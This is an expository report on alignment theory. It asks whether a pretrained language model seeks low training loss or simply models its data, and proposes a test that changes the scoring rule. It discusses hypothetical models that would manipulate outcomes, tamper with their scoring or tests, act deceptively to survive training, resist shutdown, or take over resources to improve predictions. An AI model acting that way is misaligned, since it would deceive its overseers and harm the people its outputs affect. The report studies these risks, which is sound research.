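# Whether a Pretrained Predictor Seeks Low Loss or Models Its Data, and How to Tell

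## Pretraining and the two descriptions of a predictor

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. In a stage called pretraining, developers run a very large body of existing writing through the network and repeatedly adjust it to give more probability to what the writers wrote. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work on the statistical structure of language around 1950.

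People describe a pretrained network in two ways. In the first, the network only estimates what comes next in the text. In the second, it aims for a low loss (the penalty that training computes from its errors), and it estimates the text well because good estimates keep the loss low. When the text is fixed, meaning that someone wrote it beforehand and the network's outputs cannot change it, both kinds of system would give the same answers, so training performance cannot distinguish them. They could still behave differently elsewhere, and this report is about where they would differ and what test would reveal it. Which of the two is more likely to come out of training is a separate question.

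### How a network learns from text

Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 100 percent.

Suppose the text so far reads "She put the kettle on the", and the network assigns a probability of 0.50 to "stove", 0.30 to "hob", 0.15 to "table" and 0.05 to everything else combined. The next word is "hob". The cross-entropy loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to it, which is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If the network had assigned "hob" 0.60, the loss would have been 0.51, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61. Only the probability of the actual token affects the loss, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The model's overall loss is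 the average over all tokens.

Training then makes a gradient update, a small change to the network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it computes) in the direction that lowers the loss. The network derives its probabilities from raw scores, or logits. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) writes the gradient for these scores as *q* − *e*, where *q* is the list of predicted probabilities and *e* is a list with a 1 for the token that came and a 0 for every other. In the example, the gradient is +0.50 for "stove", −0.70 for "hob", +0.15 for "table" and +0.05 for the rest. The update moves against the gradient, so the score of "hob" rises and the others fall in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

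Repeating such updates on this one sentence would push the probability of "hob" toward 1. But the training set contains many similar sentences, some of which have "stove" instead. The updates cancel out when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows in the data, and a model that reproduces those frequencies has the lowest possible loss on that data.

The training program calculates the loss of 1.20 after the network has made its prediction, then adjusts the parameters without giving the network that number. A network could go through all of pretraining without ever receiving its loss as an input.

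In pretraining, the network makes every prediction from the true preceding tokens, never from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts the token after "hob", its input is the real sentence, including "hob", even though it had given "stove" a higher probability. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that the first token of a document has nothing before it to predict it from. Developers usually solve this by putting a marker at the start of every document.

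Even with teacher forcing, later positions in a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, can use what the network computed at earlier ones. Training therefore also shapes the computation at "kettle" to help with later predictions. The network's output probabilities don't affect later predictions, because training uses them only to compute the loss against the actual token.

To generate text, a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Unlike in pretraining, the input then includes tokens drawn from the network's own predictions.

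A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions if the text looks like an exam. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on demonstrations of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which some procedure scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more frequent. A stage between pretraining and post-training is now sometimes called "mid-training". The two descriptions apply primarily to the base model, because its loss measures only how well it predicts existing text. Post-training adds other scores, which the model's own outputs affect.

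### Two forecasters

Suppose a radio station pays two weather forecasters a bonus based on their stated probabilities, using the same logarithmic rule. Both think rain has a 70 percent chance. The first says 70 because that is what she believes. The second says 70 because she wants the bonus and has worked out that, under this rule, no other number would earn her more on average. Listeners could follow both for years without hearing any difference between their forecasts.

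The station then moves them to the financial desk, where they forecast whether a shaky bank will face a run by Friday. The bank's depositors are listening. The first forecaster faces a puzzle, because the odds depend partly on what she announces, but she has no stake in the outcome. The second has noticed that confidently forecasting a run might cause one, and that the bonus is largest for a forecast that is confident and right.

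A data-modeling predictor is like the first forecaster: its output is its estimate of the probability of each next token, given a data source, the process it takes the text to come from. A loss-seeking predictor is like the second. It represents its loss and chooses the output it expects to make that loss lowest. (Both definitions need more precision than this, and get it in the next section.)

The comparison is misleading in one respect. Both women know about the bonus, even though the honest one ignores it. A network, however, may contain no representation of its loss.

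### Selected by loss, or aiming at it

Training selects every pretrained model for low loss, whatever goes on inside the network. Whether the network itself represents the loss and steers toward it is a separate question, and the answer may differ between models. People often infer that a model "tries to minimize loss" because it "was trained to minimize loss", but this doesn't follow.

The blogger Scott Alexander addressed a related mistake in his 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*: the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors and therefore do not think. He argues that this confuses what a system was optimized for with what it thinks about. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is thinking about the arithmetic, not about sex or how the right answer will lead to good grades, a good job and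 eventually children. A monk swears celibacy with a brain that evolution optimized for reproduction. Likewise, in his view, next-token prediction built the machinery inside a language model, but that machinery need not contain any thought about next tokens.

He admits that the analogy is slightly off. Evolution corresponds better to the companies that design the models. The closer human counterpart of next-token prediction is the brain's constant prediction of its own sensory input, which is how the brain learns, according to one influential theory.

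His example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating one against another, which nobody would have guessed from the loss function.

The argument shows that a system need not aim at the quantity it was selected for, but not that such systems never do. Alexander's own analogy supplies a counterexample: a couple at a fertility clinic are deliberately pursuing something very close to what evolution selected for. The line-break result doesn't settle the question either. A predictor would have to count characters whether it was seeking low loss or modeling its data, so finding the counting mechanism gives little evidence about what the count is for.

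Selection can even produce behavior that looks purposeful. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model, and it spreads to papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on newer text, any network that has the computation behind the explanation predicts those pages well, so training reinforces that computation. The computation has lowered the loss by changing the text that later models are trained on, and no model needed to want this or know about it. So a pattern of outputs that makes later text easier to predict is weak evidence of a loss-seeking predictor, unless one can also rule out this kind of blind feedback.

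### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in an argument about whether language models are agents. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators". Alexander recounts in *Janus' Simulators* that earlier writers on AI risk had spent the 2010s debating which of several imagined designs would be safest, including agents that pursue goals and oracles that only answer questions. Janus argued that GPT was none of these.

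The essay had to address the view that GPT is an agent whose single goal is to predict text correctly. Such an agent should want text to be easy to predict, and should make it easier when it can. It should also want to become a better predictor and object to being switched off. The argument against expecting this from GPT is that training uses teacher forcing, which never samples the model's output or evaluates the output's consequences, and so gives the model no reason to care about them.

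That argument is sound, but it applies only to incentives. Participants in the discussion of the essay soon recognized that a model can behave in ways that training does not push it toward. It might still come out of training with a concern for its future loss, and that concern would not raise its loss on fixed text. In principle, it could then write something that changes the text developers collect for a later training run. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing reason to expect such a model, but nobody could rule it out from its loss either.

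*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several possibilities for what an advanced pretrained model does internally, and notes that we do not know which is right. The model might be a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power. Three other possibilities bear directly on the present question: an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss, an agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy, and a predictive model of the world. Unlike the second agent, the first can aim only to reduce its loss on the current token, so finding that a model is short-sighted would not by itself show that it models its data rather than seeks low loss.

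Hubinger and his co-authors built their own proposals on the last of the three. They describe the model as predicting what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole route from the world, through the internet, to the scraped and filtered text in the training set. They also assume that the model picks each output as the best available prediction, and never picks early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. They say such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent who would do that. This exception makes it hard to design a test, because the output of a model imitating a schemer can look much like a schemer's.

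In *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton lists what a model would need before it could behave well in training in order to serve other ends later. One requirement is situational awareness, which means the model must understand that it is a model in training. When a commenter suggested that pretrained models plausibly have a goal such as minimizing loss on the next token, Wheaton, posting as DavidW, replied that a model might instead learn to predict future words from past ones, which he called "subtly but importantly different". To pursue low loss, a model needs some understanding that there is a loss. But the loss is computed only after the model has finished making its prediction, and ordinary web text gives no sign of it. Wheaton did not extend the point to reinforcement learning, where prompts often reveal a lot about the training setup.

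The commenter objected that GPT-3 probably already understood gradient descent because it had read about it. Wheaton agreed that it had the basic concepts, but thought it would need further training to apply them to itself. Web text includes a lot of writing about how language models learn, so a large model almost certainly has the concept of a loss. The disagreement should probably focus on whether that concept affects the model's choice of output, which remains open.

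Whether a predictor seeks low loss or models its data matters in practice when its outputs can change what they describe or how they are scored, which would not happen if it only predicted finished documents. People act on models' forecasts, programs run the code they write, and some of their text ends up in the next training set. A system that aims at its score could use these effects to improve it, while a system that reports its estimates would have no use for them. Past performance gives little protection. Hubinger and colleagues argue that knowing only that a model learned to predict is not enough to make any use of it safe, because it could behave in any way away from its training data.

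## What counts as seeking loss and what counts as modeling data

Write *x* for the text so far, *y* for a possible next token and *q* for the list of probabilities that a predictor outputs. A data-modeling predictor outputs

*q*(*y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*),

where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the system itself gives to *y* following *x* in text from its data source. These beliefs may be poor. A small model that knows little about kitchens still models its data if it outputs what it believes. Both kinds of predictor are what *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls autoregressive models, maps from any sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. A data-modeler's output simply is its estimate, with no further step in which it chooses what to report.

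A loss-seeking predictor does take a further step. It outputs the *q* with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum, over all *y*, of

*P*(*y* | *x*, *q*) × E[loss | *x*, *y*, *q*].

The first factor is the probability of *y* if the system outputs *q*. The second is the loss the system expects the scoring procedure to assign if *y* follows. Because *q* appears in both, the system could lower the sum by predicting better, by changing what happens, or by interfering with the scoring. If the text is fixed and the system cannot affect the scoring procedure, it can lower the sum only by predicting better, and the best *q* is *P*(*y* | *x*), the same as the data-modeler's output.

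Suppose a predictor is forecasting the next line of a live news feed, which will report whether a shaky bank has failed or survived, and depositors can see the forecast. If it gives failure a 50 percent chance, the bank fails half the time, and the expected loss is 0.69. If it gives failure a 90 percent chance, depositors panic, the bank fails 90 percent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.33. A loss-seeker prefers the second forecast. A data-modeler might make either one, since each would be accurate once made, but lower loss would not be its reason for choosing the second.

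A contributor to the forum discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* draws the same contrast for training. Developers deploy a predictor *m*, which changes the world a little, and then collect data to train a new candidate *μ*. The data depend on *m* but stay fixed as *μ* varies. An alternative is to judge each candidate on the data that its own deployment would produce. The contributor grants that optimizing for this would yield the sort of agent people worry about, but says it is really hard because it requires reasoning about each candidate's effect on the data. Ordinary training never attempts this, but a loss-seeker as defined above would attempt it for each output through its own reasoning, whatever the training program had computed.

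A data-modeler can know that its outputs have effects. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions to influence outcomes. Their proposed predictor would model other agents' plans and deceptions and forecast the effects of its own outputs, without choosing those outputs to bring about a result it prefers. A data-modeler can also plan internally. Hubinger and colleagues think any competent predictor probably has to, because a system predicting tomorrow's posts on a forum cannot model the entire world and must decide which parts to attend to. The definitions concern only how the system arrives at its output, given what it believes.

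These definitions do not depend on what training minimizes. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) proves that a model's parameters minimize the training loss exactly when they minimize the model's divergence from the data distribution, and this holds for either kind of predictor.

### Which text, and what to do with it

Hubinger and his co-authors compare possible models by which data source, or "camera", each one tracks and how it turns its beliefs about that source into an output.

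Their cross-entropy minimizer tracks the contents of the training set, on the assumption that it is in training now. They add that assumption because text seen after deployment belongs to no training set, so the model would otherwise have nothing definite to predict. The model then selects the output with the lowest cross-entropy against its estimate of the training set's contents.

An agent that maximizes long-run accuracy tracks the prompts it will receive over a long period and their correct continuations. "Correct" could mean what the training set or some broader source would contain. This agent chooses a whole policy for its outputs, so it may make a bad prediction now if that makes later ones easier. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that such a model might even be deceptive.

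A general inductor has no settled data source. It entertains many hypotheses about the process that produces its text, possibly every computable one, and reweights them by Bayes' rule as tokens arrive. Its output averages their predictions according to their current weights. A predictor with a physical data source is tied to something more like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and outputs what is likely to come next there. (For a language model this has to mean the whole spread of probabilities. A model that put everything on the likeliest token would incur an infinite loss the first time another one came.)

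These last two predictors would continue a news article dated March 2031 differently, although neither seeks low loss. On websites from 2022 or earlier, such an article is almost certainly fiction or has a mistyped date, and the predictor tied to those sites should continue it accordingly. The general inductor would also allow for the possibility that its source now includes later text and the article is real news. Two models' outputs on an unusual prompt may therefore differ only because the models treat the text as coming from different sources, so comparing a loss-seeker with a data-modeler is of little use unless both model the same source.

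Hubinger and his co-authors classify the cross-entropy minimizer in two ways. They first group it with the long-run agent, as a variant of a sycophantic reward maximizer, and a few pages later with the inductor and the physical predictor, as a model that is not deceptive. Both groupings make sense. The second fits their main concern, which is deception, because a model that optimizes only for the current token has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of later ones. The first fits the question here, because the minimizer computes its output from a loss, as the long-run agent does.

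### Three aims that "low loss" can cover

A system that seeks low loss might aim for any of three things. The first is a low recorded loss, which is the number the training program computes and stores. The second is a good score on the actual text, meaning a small −ln *q*(*y*) for the token that came next, whatever number the program stores. The third is accuracy over a long run of predictions. In ordinary pretraining, good prediction serves all three. The first two goals differ only if something can change the recorded loss or the score on the text without changing the other, for instance by tampering with the program. Accuracy over a long run differs from the score on the current token when one output affects later text.

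An invented example shows how large the second gap can be. A model's most accurate prediction of the current token has a loss of 0.69, and the next ten tokens have a loss of 1.0 each, for a total of 10.69. A less accurate prediction has a loss of 2.30 but steers the text into boilerplate, where the next ten tokens have a loss of 0.1 each, for a total of 3.30. A system that minimizes loss on the current token makes the first prediction, and one that minimizes the total makes the second. Steering works only if the model's output becomes part of the later text, which happens when a program generates text from the model but never under teacher forcing.

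Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe two idealized agents that correspond roughly to the first and last of these aims. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite its inputs before they arrive. The reinforcement-learning agent, which receives its reward as part of its input, sets the box to show the maximum reward. The prediction-seeking agent, which earns one unit of utility each time it correctly predicts its next input, uses the box to replace its real observations with a predictable sequence, since the real ones might cause errors. Ring and Orseau note that the reward-seeker can still receive information about the world, while the prediction-seeker has to block it out. So a system that seeks a good score would corrupt different inputs from one that seeks correct predictions.

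These arguments concern ideal agents with unlimited computation. The prediction-seeker can also take actions separate from its predictions, so it can act to make its inputs easier to predict while still reporting the probabilities it believes. A language model has only its output. If it pursued long-run accuracy, it would have to use the same probabilities both to predict the next input and to influence later ones, which is why the worse prediction in the example above incurs a penalty.

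*a case for llms as self predictors* argues for seeing language models as seeking to minimize prediction error relative to their own world models, with their tokens and the consequences of those tokens acting as a control loop on their surroundings. This is a form of the loss-seeking description that people currently defend, but it replaces the training loss with error relative to the model's own expectations. That error can fall because the world comes to match the expectations, whether or not anyone computes a cross-entropy. A model of this kind is closer to Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker than to a system that seeks a low recorded loss.

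### Changing the score while the beliefs stay put

We can test which definition fits a system by changing the scoring while holding its beliefs about the text fixed. The data-modeler's output should stay the same, because its formula contains no loss, while the loss-seeker's output should move to the new optimum.

In the earlier kettle sentence, the predictor gives "stove" 0.50, "hob" 0.30, "table" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. If the loss counts triple whenever the true next word is "hob", the best output multiplies the estimate for "hob" by three and rescales the list to sum to 1. This gives "hob" about 0.56, "stove" 0.31, "table" 0.09 and the rest 0.03. A loss-seeker that knows the rule should report these figures even though its estimate for "hob" is still 0.30, while a data-modeler still reports 0.30.

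The test has three requirements. First, the system must know that the scoring rule has changed, because a loss-seeker that doesn't know will predict as before. Second, the new rule must have a different optimum. Both predictors report their beliefs under any strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only to the true probabilities, so switching from one such rule to another can't distinguish them. Third, telling the system about the change must not affect what it believes about the text. If a prompt announces that "hob" counts triple, a data-modeler might reasonably expect "hob" to appear more often in the text that follows, in which case the prompt has changed its beliefs as well as the score.

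### Adaptation by the model and adaptation by retraining

The test is a special case of an idea in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price for profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also minimizes the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition by Orseau and others is based on how far an objective helps to compress a system's behavior. *Discovering Agents* criticizes that definition because looking only at what a system actually does can miss the difference between the firm and the rock.

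Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ice carries it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse changes its choice if an experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and the mouse learns of it, or if the ice starts carrying it the wrong way more often than not. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its choice stops responding to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues use this to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake (cheese) from what it values as a means (position). They also require that the adaptation disappear when the choice no longer affects anything downstream.

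The data-modeler does not meet that last requirement. If it is told that its text now comes from American kitchens, it will lower the probability of "hob", a mainly British word. It would do the same if nobody ever read or scored its output, so the change is not for the sake of any effect.

The cutting procedure can also distinguish between a loss-seeker's possible aims. Suppose a model adjusts its outputs whenever the scoring of the actual text changes. The experimenter then has the program store the same loss record whatever the model predicts, and makes sure the model knows this. If the model keeps adjusting, it cares about the score on the text for its own sake. If it stops, it wanted the score only for its effect on the record. The experimenter has to include both the score and the record in the analysis. Kenton and colleagues point out that what counts as a goal depends on which variables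 the causal model contains, and that if the true goal is missing, its causes are identified as goals instead. A study that measured accuracy but left out the loss record would therefore mistake a record-seeker for an accuracy-seeker.

Whether a system counts as an agent under the definition in "Discovering Agents" can depend on whether the process that made it is included. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, the paper counts the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. It suggests that a search for goal-directed behavior should often include the process that created the system.

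Training has to be excluded for the present question. Developers could retrain any ordinary network with the triple penalty on "hob", and it would end up assigning "hob" about 0.56 in that sentence. Gradient updates would produce this change as readily in a network that had never represented a loss as in a loss-seeker. If training counted, every pretrained predictor would be seeking low loss. Kenton and colleagues face a similar issue with a reinforcement-learning design in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward and another uses the prediction to choose actions. They classify the critic as an agent whose utility is the negative squared error of its prediction. That may be the right description of a critic that is still learning, but it leaves open whether a finished critic would behave differently if told that its errors now counted differently.

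So the parameters must stay frozen during the test, and the model must get information about the new scoring from its input. The test would be pointless on a thermostat, which can't take in that information. A frozen language model can change its output a great deal in response to a paragraph of text, so it has a way to adapt without retraining.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a language model could aim at low loss but be too poor at arithmetic to find the 0.56. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their procedure finds the right agents and goals excludes this case, since it assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change.

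### Four cases

A **lookup table** could, in principle, have a row for every possible context, each listing probabilities for the next token. If someone filled it in from the frequencies in a large library, it would resemble the rock, because its rows would match the data and nothing in it would respond to a score. Someone could instead copy every row from a loss-seeker, including the rows for contexts that introduce a new scoring rule. The copy would pass the test for loss-seeking, but it would not meet the definition, because it would represent no loss and choose nothing. The test therefore provides evidence about how a system works but cannot replace the definition. In practice, no such table could exist because there are far too many contexts, and a system small enough to build has to compute its answers somehow.

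A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage she gives. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, she could be calibrated by saying 30 percent every day, without checking the day's conditions. Two good forecasters may be equally calibrated even if one is trying to earn a bonus for accuracy and the other doesn't know the bonus exists. Calibration relates forecasts to outcomes, so it cannot show which of the two would adjust her forecasts if the station changed what the bonus rewards.

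A model can predict a score-obsessed character without seeking low loss itself. Suppose the prompt is a story about a student who will write anything for a high mark. If the story says that the examiner rewards long answers, the model continues with a long answer, because that is what the student would write. The model would count as seeking low loss only if it responded to a change in how its own prediction is scored while its beliefs about the student stayed the same. These two responses to scoring are easy to confuse in an experiment, especially if the prompt describes the character as a language model.

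An agent can also seek low loss for the sake of an unrelated goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a model that wants paperclips. Its "camera" counts paperclips, and it predicts text well only to stay in the training process. If it learns of the triple penalty and thinks its survival depends on the score, it will report 0.56 for "hob", just as a loss-seeker would. The cutting procedure distinguishes it from a system that wants low loss for its own sake. Once the paperclip model learns that its score no longer affects what happens to it, it stops trying to improve the score, while the other system keeps trying. During training, the paperclip model does choose the outputs it expects to minimize its loss, so it fits the definition of a loss-seeker for only as long as low loss is useful to it.

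### Whether a difference that never shows in training is a difference

Two predictors that give the same output on every training example can still behave differently on other inputs, because training examples are a small part of what a model can receive. Calling one of them a loss-seeker can therefore describe a real difference in behavior. The two formulas, for example, agree when the text is fixed and the scoring is the usual one, but they give 0.30 and 0.56 when "hob" counts triple.

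A better version of the objection comes from philosophy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that every system with inputs and outputs can be understood as if it pursued a goal, so we need some further principle to pick out the systems that meaningfully have one. One candidate is how useful it is to describe the system that way. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a question of how well that description models it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure of how goal-directed a system is with respect to a given utility function. If the utility is low loss and the measure uses only outputs on fixed text, it must give the same value to a loss-seeker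 and a data-modeler with the same beliefs.

Someone who accepts all of this can still use the distinction, because the two descriptions predict different outputs once the scoring rule changes. If a model that understands the new rule still reports 0.30, loss-seeking becomes the less useful description of it, which is the only sense in which that description could be wrong on Dennett's view. The objection shows only that if two systems, like the loss-seeker and its copied table, gave the same outputs in every context, under every scoring rule and whatever effects those outputs had, someone who cared only about outputs would have no reason to distinguish them.

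The difference is harder to detect in a model's behavior than to state. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that manages its own computing resources and starts to treat the rest of the world as a computing resource too. They think it would be very difficult to identify such a model from its behavior, at least without deceiving it about its situation. The same problem affects any test in which the model is told about a new scoring rule, because a loss-seeker that treats the announcement as unreliable has no reason to change its output.

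## Why both make the same predictions on fixed text

A data-modeler outputs its beliefs by definition. A loss-seeker outputs whatever it expects to give the lowest loss, so the two agree on fixed text if outputting the system's beliefs has a lower expected loss than any other output.

Suppose a weather report reads "Tomorrow we expect", and a predictor thinks that the next word will be "rain" with probability 0.7 or "sun" with probability 0.3. Write *p* for these beliefs and *q* for the probabilities the system outputs. If *q* can change neither the text nor the scoring, the expected loss is

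*L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*),

where the sum runs over every token *y* that the system thinks possible. Adding and subtracting ln *p*(*y*) inside the sum splits it in two:

*L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) + Σ *p*(*y*) ln [*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

The first part, *H*(*p*), is the entropy of *p*, a measure of how uncertain the system is about the next token. It doesn't depend on *q*, so no choice of output can lower it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss the system expects from reporting *q* when it believes *p*.

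This extra loss is never negative. For any positive number *t*, ln *t* is at most *t* − 1, and the two are equal only when *t* = 1. Setting *t* = *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) gives

−KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln [*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] ≤ Σ [*q*(*y*) − *p*(*y*)] ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the beliefs sum to 1 and the reported probabilities for the same tokens sum to at most 1. Both steps are equalities only if *q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) for every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when *q* = *p*.

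For the weather report, the losses in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) are:

| Report for "rain" and "sun" | Loss if "rain" follows | Loss if "sun" follows | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The overconfident report has the lowest loss of the three when "rain" follows, but its loss is so high when "sun" follows that its average loss is the highest.

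The proof does not use the true frequency of rain. Even if a predictor's probabilities for rain are badly wrong, reporting them minimizes its expected loss as calculated from those same probabilities, so ignorance alone cannot make a loss-seeker and a data-modeler give different predictions.

The result extends to whole documents. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each position, and under teacher forcing each output affects only the loss at its own position. In the earlier boilerplate example, a worse prediction of the current token lowered the total loss because it made the next ten tokens easier to predict. On fixed text, the loss on each of those ten tokens is 1.0 whatever the model outputs, so the worse prediction gives a total loss of 12.30 instead of 10.69, and even a system that seeks accuracy over a long run has no reason to make it.

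It doesn't matter either that the model predicts one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that a good enough next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences, because by the chain rule of probability, multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text.

### The four conditions

The proof needs four conditions:

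1. **The two systems share their beliefs about the data source.** Otherwise they start from different values of *p*, as they might once a model is in use and no training set contains the next token.
2. **The output does not affect what comes next.** The proof holds *p* constant while *q* varies, which would be wrong for a public forecast of a bank run.
3. **The scoring rule is strictly proper.** The logarithmic loss is, but a loss that counts triple for one word is not.
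4. **The output cannot alter the scoring.** The proof takes the loss on token *y* to be −ln *q*(*y*) and nothing else, which could fail if a model writes code that can edit its own tests.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes the strictly proper rules of Condition 3 from merely proper ones, under which another report may score as well on average as the true probabilities. It treats higher scores as better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature reverses the sign, so lower scores are better and a scoring rule is in effect a loss function.

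Ordinary pretraining meets the last three conditions because the text already exists, the loss is logarithmic, and a program outside the network computes the loss. Condition 1 is a stipulation about which systems to compare. A loss-seeker that knows a lot about kitchens will predict recipes better than a data-modeler that doesn't, but the difference comes from that knowledge.

### Why low loss favors neither description

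In Bayesian terms, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses through the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If a loss-seeker and a data-modeler with the same beliefs give identical outputs on the training text, the likelihood ratio for those outputs is 1. Someone who starts out thinking a model is four times as likely to be a data-modeler as a loss-seeker should still think so after checking its predictions on a trillion tokens. Testing the model on documents kept out of training doesn't help either, since those are fixed text too.

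The ratio could differ from 1 if the two kinds of system tended to have different beliefs. Perhaps representing the loss takes up capacity that a network could have used to learn about the world. A very low loss would then count slightly against loss-seeking. But training performance can't reveal this tendency, so one would already have to know about it from another source.

The choice between the two explanations must therefore rest on other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or its behavior where a condition fails, and on prior reasons to expect one kind of system over the other.

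### Simplicity as a prior consideration

Hubinger and colleagues use simplicity to judge in advance how likely training is to produce a deceptive model, one that has some other long-term goal and predicts well only to get through training. The usual argument for expecting such models assumes that the goal developers want is complicated. If a deceptive model's own goal takes far less information to specify, a training process that favors simple models may favor the deceptive model, which can infer what its developers want to see while it is running.

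They measure complexity by how much information it takes to specify a goal once the model has a good model of the world, which any successful predictor needs. Specifying "satisfy human preferences" still takes a lot of information, because the model must pick out what human preferences are. Specifying prediction takes very little, because almost all the difficulty is in modeling the world, and minimizing the cross-entropy loss should be "almost trivial to encode" on top of that. A different goal therefore makes a deceptive model little or no simpler.

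Hubinger and his co-authors identify a weak point in their own argument. The model also has to specify its data source, which they call a "camera", and there are many ways to extend a data source to situations that training didn't cover. The simplest is probably to consider every process that could have produced the input, but that includes simulations, and ruling them out takes extra information. A deceptive model may not need this information, since it can adopt whatever extension gives it the most power, although it still has to specify how to observe its own goal. They suggest collecting the real data in as simple a way as possible, so that the process has a short description.

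As a way to choose between loss-seeking and data-modeling, the argument has a more basic limitation, which is that it compares both with deception rather than with each other. Hubinger and colleagues expect differences in how models turn beliefs into outputs to be relatively minor, but a loss-seeker and a data-modeler differ in exactly that way.

A data-modeler reports its estimate, while a loss-seeker also has to represent a loss and search for the best report, which should take a little more information. But "whatever is in the training set" may be a shorter description of a data source than a list of websites and dates. It isn't clear which saving is larger, or how strongly training favors short descriptions.

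Hubinger and colleagues also argue that early in pretraining a model has little incentive to understand its own situation, which would count against loss-seeking at that stage. They expect the incentive to grow, because a model that understands its situation can better predict how developers selected its data or what other AI systems would write.

### Limited capacity

A real network cannot learn everything about its data, so training favors some errors over others. Suppose a small network can't distinguish two equally common contexts, and "rain" follows in 90 percent of cases in one and 50 percent in the other. Across both contexts, "rain" follows 70 percent of the time. A data-modeler that can't tell the contexts apart predicts 0.7 because that is its estimate of the probability, and a loss-seeker with the same limitation also predicts 0.7 because that minimizes its expected loss.

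The two may not make the same predictions if the system can report only certain probabilities. Suppose a network believes the probability of rain is 0.7 but can output only 0.5 or 0.9. A loss-seeker trying to minimize logarithmic loss chooses 0.5, because its expected loss is 0.693 rather than 0.765. Under squared error, which is also strictly proper, it would be indifferent, since both reports are off by 0.2. The definition of a data-modeler doesn't determine which output it would choose, because it can't output its belief. But training on the logarithmic loss would push either kind of network toward 0.5, and real language models can output much more finely spaced probabilities.

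Capacity also affects how a system forms its beliefs. A loss-seeker could concentrate on learning whatever it expects to lower its loss most, while a data-modeler might have other priorities. The two would then make different predictions because they had learned different things, which violates Condition 1, but they would still report their beliefs in the same way.

### Computation that serves later tokens

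Training also shapes a transformer's earlier computation to help with later predictions. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* therefore concludes that training can reduce accuracy on the next token to improve accuracy over the whole sequence. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". This might look like the long-run loss-seeking that the definitions were meant to exclude from data-modeling.

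The post distinguishes such preparation from choosing outputs for their effects. It describes pretraining on human text as consequence-blind, meaning that a prediction should not depend on its own effects. A commenter illustrates the difference with a network in three parts. The first part summarizes the input. The second uses the summary to predict one item, and the third uses the summary and the true first item to predict a second item. Training shapes the summary to help with both predictions, so if space is limited, the summary may lose detail that the first prediction needed.

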